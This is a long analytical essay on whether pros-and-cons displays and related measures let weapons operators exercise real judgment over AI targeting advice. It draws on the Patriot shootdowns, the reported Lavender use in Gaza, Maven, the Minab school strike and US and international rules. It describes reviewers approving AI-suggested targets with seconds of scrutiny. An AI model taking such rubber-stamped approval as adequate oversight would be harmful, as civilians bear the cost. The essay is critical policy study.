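Seeing the software fail in training should help operators catch its errors, but there does not seem to be any published experiment in which a military exposed weapons operators to wrong advice in training and then measured whether they caught more errors without rejecting more good advice. Experience alone does not guarantee that operators will notice problems. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem when the automation gave no alert.

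Training risks making operators suspicious of all advice. Suppose operators accept 95 per cent of right advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice before a course, and 80 and 30 per cent afterwards. The course has halved their commission errors, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d') is about 1.4 both before and after. If the software is right about 950 of 1,000 contacts, their mistakes rise from about 78 (48 from rejecting right advice and 30 from accepting wrong advice) to 205 (190 and 15).

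A briefing can have a similar effect. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When the instructions led them to expect a threat, they reported more hostile people but did not become significantly better at spotting the real ones. There were also signs that they misidentified more friends and civilians. If a warning about enemies can make soldiers more willing to fire, a warning about faulty software could plausibly make operators less willing to trust it.

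A convincing training study would need the same safeguards as a trial of a display. It would also have to test operators on kinds of error that the course had not covered, because an operator who has learned that the software confuses drones with light aeroplanes may still miss a bad radar position. It would then have to retest them after they had worked with accurate software for weeks, long enough for complacency to return.

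### Do soldiers need explanations at all?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) doubts that explanations matter much to the people who use weapons. He argues that explanations mainly help engineers, who need to know why a system failed so that they can fix it, while soldiers need to predict when it will work. Many autonomous weapons, such as close-in guns that pick out incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading, contain no AI to explain. Wood compares a soldier using opaque AI to someone who works with an animal in combat. A dog handler can learn when to rely on the dog without knowing how it recognizes a scent.

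Wood also warns that an explanation can make a system seem less prone to error than it is. Most of the civilian experiments with explanations support this warning.

The argument is strong against screens that show the software's inner workings, because an operator with three minutes has no use for a diagram of which parts of a neural network responded to contact 41. The argument is weaker against a pros-and-cons display, because "began near a civilian airstrip" is a fact about the aircraft that the operator would want to know even if a person, rather than the software, had suggested the label.

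To approve a particular shot, an operator also needs to know more than how the weapon usually behaves. Wood accepts that a person who approves each attack must be able to judge the system's reliability and stop it if necessary. To do that for contact 41, the operator needs to know whether the software tends to get this kind of case wrong.

A display could show how often the software is wrong about a particular kind of aircraft without explaining the software's reasoning. For example, it could include the line "wrong about one in four slow aircraft at this height". This may well be more useful to the operator than another reason in favour of the software's label, provided that the developers have tested enough slow aircraft to know the figure.

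### The choices compared

| Design choice | Effect on reliance | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the software's overall reliability | More appropriate trust and reliance | Little, once developers have measured it | Moderate: a simulated infantry task |
| Show live confidence for each case | Fewer stalls and better estimates of accuracy among pilots, but no overall benefit in a vehicle task | Can add time and workload when confidence is low | Moderate but mixed |
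| Combine the label and its reliability in one graphic | More appropriate reliance, and better sensitivity when the graphic dims | Little screen space | Limited: one simulated experiment |
| Show a flickering bar or dots | No clear fall in errors, and possibly less caution about distant targets | May lead to more wrong "enemy" calls | Weak: 29 soldiers in virtual reality |
| Use graphic ratings with three verbal levels | Unknown | Hides small changes and makes firing rules harder to apply | Weak: mostly officers' preferences and older laboratory work |
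| Show reasoning and expected outcomes | Better acceptance of good plans and rejection of bad ones in several experiments | Workload need not rise, but people may check less | Moderate for planning, weak for identifying targets |
| Make people decide first, wait or ask for advice | Less reliance on wrong advice | Time, and people dislike it | Moderate for civilians, untested on weapons |
| Prompt people to slow down and check | No gain in accuracy | Time | Limited: one experiment |
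| Add reflection machines or defeaters | Unknown | Time and attention | Untested proposal |
| Train operators on wrong advice | Unknown, and may only make them suspicious | Training time and repeated testing | No direct evidence |

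## What happens to the operator's judgment at the speed of real operations?

In a fast operation, an operator may have time to read only a few reasons and to check one or two of them, or none. How well the operator uses that time depends on the screen, training, doctrine and what commanders have ordered the operator to check. The public record of real strikes rarely shows how much each of these mattered, and none of the cases below is known to have involved a pros-and-cons display.

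### One minute at a Patriot battery

American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Ten days later another missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which a pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

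In 2004, a British board of inquiry reported that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They queried its transponder, which had probably failed, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The board found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missile types worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending towards its airfield met those criteria. The Patriot crew had trained to recognize threats but not false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

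An operator can read a short list of contrary evidence in a minute, but someone would have had to put the right items on it. The most useful item would have been a warning about the label itself, such as "jets descending to land also meet these criteria". To write that warning, someone would first have had to notice the flaw in the criteria, and fixing the criteria would then have been better than adding the warning.

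The crew also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Software that mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,500 as a missile would produce about nine false labels, as many as there were real missiles. If the crew believed every label, about half of the targets it fired at would be friendly aircraft.

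Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the board traced the friendly-fire incidents to a series of human and machine failures. The board criticized Patriot's displays as well as its operating philosophy, protocols and software.

### Two services with similar machines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has very similar modes. Either system can leave identification to the crew, identify contacts automatically, pick out threats for the crew to engage, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. But the two services use these modes differently.

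Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that Army training drilled crews by rote instead of exercising their judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews more reason to trust it. They learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person still approved engaging a wrongly identified contact.

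The Navy put more weight on its sailors' decisions. Several sailors work to identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Even so, the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from Aegis and shot down an airliner.

A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the transponder equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at any contact that gave no reply. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". With only a minute to decide, a sailor trained to doubt the equipment would therefore treat a silent contact much as a Patriot crew would. Such doctrine sets the response threshold in advance, so a sailor could find a row of contrary evidence fairly persuasive and still have instructions to treat the contact as hostile.

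The comparison suggests that crews can develop very different habits with similar automation, so the results of a display trial in one service may not hold in another. It can't show how much of the difference is due to doctrine, training or displays, because the services fought in different wars with different equipment, and the Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

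Israel's military has reportedly used two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. Lavender reportedly identifies individuals as possible militants, while Gospel marks buildings and other structures (Qalyoen, 2026, *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*). The systems' design and training data are not public.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. The officers also said that the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. According to them, the army then approved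 the system for general use without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence.

If that sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The two accounts disagree about what analysts had to do, and the military has not published approval logs that could settle the matter.

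The answer matters for display design. If the officers are right, someone who spent 20 seconds on a target may have done everything the army asked, and a table of pros and cons would probably have made little difference because nobody had to read it. If the military is right, the same officer broke the rules, perhaps because of automation bias, perhaps just to get through the day's list. An order to check very little can distort oversight, as can the cognitive bias, system error and speed that Dorsey and Bo (2025) name in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*.

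Software can also increase the pressure by finding more targets. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* cites a former Israeli chief of staff who said one system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before it. A single team reviewing them all would have gone from about one target a week to one every 14 minutes, day and night.

### A thousand targets in a day

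Tech Brew reports that the Maven Smart System helped pick and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It adds that identifying targets took about 2,000 intelligence analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but apparently only about 20 people with AI.

Maven can now handle more than that. GZERO Media (2026), summarizing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. This is consistent with automation bias, but it is one person's experience, and accepting a potential target is not the same as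 ordering a strike.

Whether it was a mistake depends on the software's accuracy. The Pentagon's published figures are from 2024, when Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts about 84 per cent. Livingstone (2026) adds in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. At those rates, an operator who accepted everything would do worse than one who ignored the software. But these figures are old, and they measure whether the software can tell a truck from a tree, which is a different task from telling a barracks from a school.

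The figure of 5,000 targets a day is also a measure of capacity, not a count of approvals. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 American strikes in Iran, almost all with some support from Maven. No public record shows that people approved 5,000 targets on any one day.

### How many reasons can a reviewer check?

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. One reviewer working without a pause would therefore have 86 seconds per target at 1,000 targets a day, and 17 seconds at 5,000. With more people, the average is

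time per target = (reviewers × working seconds per reviewer) ÷ targets

The table for contact 41 contains nine entries and about 80 words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, it takes 20 seconds to read. Suppose that checking an entry against its source, for example by opening the radar track, takes another 30 seconds. If each reviewer works for eight hours, they could do this much:

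| Reviewers | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Entries checked | Time per target at 5,000 a day | Entries checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one on duty at a time) | 86 seconds | 2 | 17 seconds | 0 |
| 20 | 9 min 36 s | All 9 | 1 min 55 s | 3 |
| 100 | 48 minutes | All 9 | 9 min 36 s | All 9 |

In 17 seconds, the reviewer can't finish reading. The middle row uses the figure of 20 people from Tech Brew's report, but nothing suggests that they reviewed the targets. The number of reviewers is not public, so nobody outside the military can tell which row is closest to the truth. If two people have to approve every target separately, the times in the table halve.

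Each check may also take longer than thirty seconds, since people took about two and a half minutes to judge a single factual claim with the help of Wikipedia paragraphs.

All these averages are for checking done on the day of the strike, but the review of a building can start much earlier. If planners spread the review of 1,000 buildings over a month, one reviewer on duty at all times would have 43 minutes for each. Early review isn't possible for contact 41 or for a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel.

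Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. With an average of 86 seconds per target, they could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 targets and almost ten minutes on each of the other 100. But they have to know which 100 need the extra time. If they choose by the software's confidence, a wrong label with high confidence will get only 30 seconds.

Few experiments show how time pressure changes people's use of a display. In the experiments on French aircrew and on adults identifying aircraft, everyone had ten seconds or less, so we can't tell how they would have used the advice with several minutes. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared people solving logic puzzles with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used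 the help differently from everyone else. The display that works best in an unhurried trial may therefore be the wrong one for a crew with a minute to decide.

### The warnings about the school in Minab

A missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. Iranian state media said it killed 168 children and 14 teachers. According to preliminary findings described in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information while attacking the Revolutionary Guard base next door.

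The fence between the school and the base was there by 2016, so the military had years to notice this mistake before the day of the strike, when about 1,000 targets would have left 86 seconds to check each one. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to the defence secretary citing public reporting that one analyst raised concerns about the site as early as 2019. The Decoder, summarizing a *Los Angeles Times* report, blames the missed note partly on systems that did not exchange data.

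Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But senior commanders apparently did have a reason. In July 2026 three sources told CNN that commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that these alerts appeared in the target-development platform itself and called for someone to re-verify the old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the commanders ignored them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

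If this is right, it weakens the case for a row of assumptions that gives the date of the last check, because the commanders already had a warning of that kind and went ahead. They ignored a correct alert, which is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias, at least at that step.

The alert may have been easy to ignore because it didn't single out the school. Common Dreams quotes a law professor as saying that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If 400 of 1,000 targets carried the same alert, and checking each one against recent satellite pictures took half an hour, the checks would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. The analyst's 2019 note would have pointed to one building, so connecting it to the target list would probably have done more good than making the general alert larger or brighter, though commanders could still have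 overruled the note.

Commanders could also have insisted on the existing checks. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, teams that advise on civilians in the area, and confirmation that a target is lawful before anyone approves a strike. If commanders cut these steps to save time, the operator had less information for judging a strike, regardless of how the display was designed.

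The military has not published its full findings. An outside general submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to Cohen, and an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Central Command had also restricted access to the investigators' interview findings, so people still choosing targets may not have learned from the mistake. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reported in October, citing a Bloomberg story, that the report would stay closed until after 3 November at the earliest, and no public version appears to have followed.

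No published finding establishes that AI, or the way a screen presented its output, contributed to the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people instead. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public finding shows that the school was among them. The Kaine letter refers to "preselected lists", which suggests that at least some targets were chosen before the war. AI could still have contributed, for example by ranking the site or by speeding up the process so much that nobody verified old entries.

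### Would another display have prevented these mistakes?

No one can rerun the engagement with a different display, so we can't know whether a line about descending jets would have saved the Tornado. The crew might have read it and fired anyway, because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

Accidents are also too rare to use for comparing displays. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. If a better display had cut the expected number from two to one, two or more shootdowns would still occur by chance in about a quarter of such wars, and a military that had adopted the display could easily conclude that it had failed.

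The public record is also skewed, because inquiries examine disasters. When a crew notices something odd about a contact and holds fire, there may be no report. Without those cases, nobody can work out how often crews catch the software's errors, or whether the crews who caught them saw different information from those who didn't.

In larger samples of strikes, it is hard to tell what caused a change in civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into Maven's early use in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced the software, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. That is a fair challenge to claims that AI targeting protects civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the places where militants hid could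 all have changed in the same years. Even if Maven was responsible, the cause could have been its algorithms, its screen or the extra strikes it made possible.

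## Can such a display satisfy a demand for human judgment?

A pros-and-cons display can help an operator exercise judgment, but it can't by itself satisfy a demand for human judgment. The operator also needs time to read it, a way to check it and the authority to refuse. The main American and international texts on autonomous weapons mostly call for understandable screens and trained users. None of them requires proof that operators make better decisions with their current display than with another.

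### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That phrase has no formal definition. Just Security reports that American diplomats at the UN said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

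The directive's more specific rules for interfaces are meant to let operators make informed decisions about targets, but they are still mostly about the weapon. The 2023 version keeps the 2012 requirements and adds a call for screens that show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. A screen that read "Attack drone. Firing in 3:00 unless you press Stop" could comply with these rules.

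Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to "relevant personnel" and that those personnel can audit and explain. This could include a row of contrary evidence, but the relevant personnel might be engineers or investigators rather than the person at the screen.

The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do and in using it with appropriate judgment. The directive does not mention automation bias.

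### Does the directive require proof?

Just before a weapon enters service, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that tests or exercises have "demonstrated" that the interface, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgment. This is the nearest thing to a requirement for proof, but a display can allow judgment without improving it. In the earlier example, displays A and B both allowed judgment, but B led to half as many wrong approvals. A demonstration that tested only A would not have revealed this difference.

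Many weapons also don't need this review. Exempt weapons include supervised ones that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against urgent or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The battery facing contact 41 would probably qualify. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The directive covers only weapons, so it appears not to apply to Maven's targeting screen.

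The directive's general testing rules, which also apply to exempt weapons, may be a better basis for demanding a trial. They call for realistic tests to minimize failures, and the directive defines "failure" to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. If a misleading screen led an operator to shoot down a light aeroplane, that would seem to fit the definition. A test office could therefore insist on measuring how often this happens, although the directive gives no acceptable error rate and doesn't require a comparison between displays.

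### The 2026 revisions

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a deadline for updating the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These could include trials of operators with different displays, but the memorandum doesn't mention such trials, and some of the methods may remain classified.

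Gallego (2026), an American senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

Officials and outside experts disagree about what the current directive guarantees. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, and the phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in the 2023 version either.

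The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill contains more detailed rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require weapons to give their controllers "adequate monitoring data" and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could fill one of the biggest gaps in the public record by including cases where a crew noticed a false label and held fire.

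The draft also sets criteria for testing, but it would give much of the work to a Pentagon test office whose proposed budget had just fallen by two-thirds. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, the Arms Control Association called final passage uncertain.

### What governments have agreed internationally

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The declaration calls for training so that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its limits, can make judgments that suit the context, and are less prone to automation bias. It is not legally binding, and a government could follow this provision by running a course, even if the course did not work.

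Draft texts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also included measures to reduce automation bias in operators. In principle, a training course would not satisfy this wording unless it reduced the bias. To show that a measure had done so, a government would have to test how operators respond to correct and incorrect advice before and after it was introduced.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. It is too early to know whether the text will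 set a standard for what an operator must see before approving an attack.

### How a display could support lawful judgment

The legal case for a pros-and-cons display starts from duties people already have. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

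Both duties depend on someone noticing contrary evidence. If civil air-traffic control confirms that contact 41 is a light aeroplane with a broken transponder, the display should move that entry from "missing data" to "contrary evidence" and alert the operator to the change. A recommendation display that still read "Engage" could hide the fact that obliges the operator to stop.

Greater caution may also have legal value even when operators get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In civilian experiments, arguments on both sides made people reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, so the total number of mistakes might not fall. But the Protocol requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a display that made operators more hesitant to attack people could bring their decisions closer to the law. This argument is weaker for contact 41, because a drone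 that gets through may kill people at the airfield.

A display can also create a record if the system saves the table as it stood when the operator approved the shot. Investigators could then see which evidence was available, which assumptions were wrong and how long the operator had. Such records could help resolve disputes like the one over what Israeli analysts had to check before approving a strike in Gaza. They could also help commanders notice an operator who had approved 400 targets in a row at ten seconds each.

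The record can show that "began near a civilian airstrip" was on the screen, but not that anyone read or understood it. If investigators examine every mistaken attack but seldom examine a decision to hold fire, the record could also lead operators to reject valid targets to protect themselves.

### When approval becomes a formality

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, draws on Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) for three conditions of real oversight. People need to understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation around the attack, and be able to scrutinize the machine's output instead of deferring to it. A pros-and-cons display mainly helps the operator understand the situation. It can also help the operator scrutinize the output if there is time to check the entries, but it may do little to help them understand the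 system, which depends on training and test results.

A display could even make poor oversight look adequate. Dorsey and Bo's concerns about bias, system error and speed apply as much to an operator with a full table of pros and cons as to one with a single button. If the operator would press "approve" whatever objections the table listed, the table does not affect the decision, but an official could still cite it as evidence of human control.

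In the second of Patriot's shootdowns in 2003, the tactical director apparently did not realize that an order would lead to an attack. After the loss of the British Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to ARI, which cites the Patriot researcher John Hawley, the director then ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, and the system automatically engaged. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

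So the process included a human step, but no human decision to fire. A warning that "ready" meant "fire" might have made a difference. A list of evidence about the target probably wouldn't have, because the person didn't think they were deciding whether to attack it. The directive's interface rules now require the kind of information such a warning would have given, so they are more useful than they first appear.

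### Who answers for a decision nobody could check?

The Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This is reasonable, since software can't stand trial, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between an operator and the commanders who decided how much time the operator would have.

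Suppose a reviewer has 17 seconds to assess a target, but the table takes 20 seconds to read. The reviewer approves the strike, the target turns out to be civilian, and the saved table has accurate contrary evidence near the bottom. An investigator who sees only the table might conclude that the reviewer ignored a clear warning. The display would then have made the reviewer look more culpable without giving them a real chance to prevent the mistake.

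A fairer record would include the time available, the number of targets waiting, whether the reviewer could open the sources behind the entries, and who set the pace. An investigator could then tell whether the reviewer was careless or had an impossible workload.

### Turning proportionality into a score

A display about the consequences of an attack has a different legal problem. The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit, so software can combine them only if someone has chosen one.

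Suppose a planning tool estimates that an attack will kill four civilians, and a planner has given the target a military value of 10. The tool divides 4 by 10 and displays "proportionate" because the result, 0.4, is below the limit of 0.5. If another planner had given the target a value of 5, the result for the same attack would have been 0.8, and the tool would have displayed "disproportionate". The verdict depends on a value judgment that the operator may never see, and on a limit that even experts in law and ethics have not agreed on.

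The score might make decisions more consistent, but so could having every operator accept the same arbitrary limit. It would be safer to show the expected deaths, the uncertainty in that estimate and a description of the military advantage as separate entries. The operator or commander would then have to weigh the deaths against the advantage and could record their reasons. The estimate of deaths could still be wrong, since a tool will probably underestimate them if its data don't identify a building as a school.

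### Judgment before the weapon is switched on

All of these arguments assume that human judgment has to happen at the screen. Deveraux (2026) disagrees in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, arguing that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. On this view, whether a human is "in the loop" depends on where one starts tracing the process, and the Pentagon has paid too much attention to what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

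Deveraux proposes rules for certifying the people who plan and launch such attacks, deciding who can authorize them, restricting targets and situations, and holding commanders accountable when an attack goes wrong. Planning by trained and certified staff would satisfy the demand for appropriate judgment. The monograph also recommends an employment checklist and a way to share lessons from mishaps, possibly through a database like those used for aviation safety.

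The strike on the school in Minab supports part of this argument, because the military had years beforehand to correct its records. A table of assumptions would have been more useful to a planner with time to check them than to an operator who had to decide within a minute. The most important displays may therefore be the ones people use while drawing up target lists and restrictions.

But planning can't replace judgment about facts that appear later. Before contact 41 took off, a planner could authorize the battery to shoot down drones near the airfield, but could not determine whether this particular aircraft was a drone. The Tornado crew died because of a classification made in about the last minute of its flight. Deveraux partly acknowledges this difference by treating protection against incoming missiles separately, as a form of teamwork between people and machines.

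*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, combines the two approaches. It proposes controls on the weapon itself, such as limits on its targets and how long it operates; controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area; and controls on how people supervise the weapon and intervene. A pros-and-cons display belongs to the last group. If the display fails, a limit on the area or the type of target can still reduce the harm, so the display is safer as one control among several than as the main proof of human judgment.

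### Would five seconds be enough?

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary for a mission, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven. The five-second minimum is therefore deliberately low, and is meant to preserve some chance of intervention. ARI accepts that operators also need training, a display that shows what a recommendation is based on, and commanders who expect them to question the recommendation.

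Those figures draw on a laboratory study of drivers, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), by Lu, Coster and de Winter. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Accuracy in placing the cars levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds, but judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants did not have to decide whether a car was hostile or whether a computer had mislabelled it. The study supports the general idea that a few seconds matter, but it gives no reason to think that five seconds are enough to approve an attack.

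ARI also cites a Canadian report by Bryant and Smith, which is about two aids for telling friends from enemies and does not compare decision windows of different lengths. ARI cites no experiment in which weapons operators had to catch wrong advice under different time limits, such as two, five and twenty seconds. At ordinary reading speed, an operator could read about 20 words in five seconds, or a quarter of the table for contact 41, and would have no time left to check any of it.

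Part of ARI's own argument suggests that a five-second minimum is too short. ARI maintains that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it. It puts its main example, the Tornado shootdown, at less than ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry found that the crew that fired had about a minute, and they still made the mistake.

The exceptions limit what the rule could achieve. Much of the historical evidence for it comes from Patriot, which would probably be exempt as a time-critical defensive system. An attack drone that loses its radio link could not wait for a distant operator's decision, so its commander would need a waiver. The rule would mostly bind weapons that still have a link and are used against less urgent targets, where operators could often take minutes. The danger in those cases is that commanders would treat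 the five-second minimum as the normal time to allow.

ARI also expects the rule to make human selection of targets the default, but a delay alone would not do that. If a weapon announces a target, waits five seconds and fires unless someone objects, the operator is still on the loop. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the target or the specific group of targets. To make human selection the default, Congress would have to require the operator's approval as well as the delay.

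The waiver may be the more valuable part of the proposal, because commanders would have to justify removing a person from the decision and tell Congress that they had done so. That benefit does not depend on the five-second figure.
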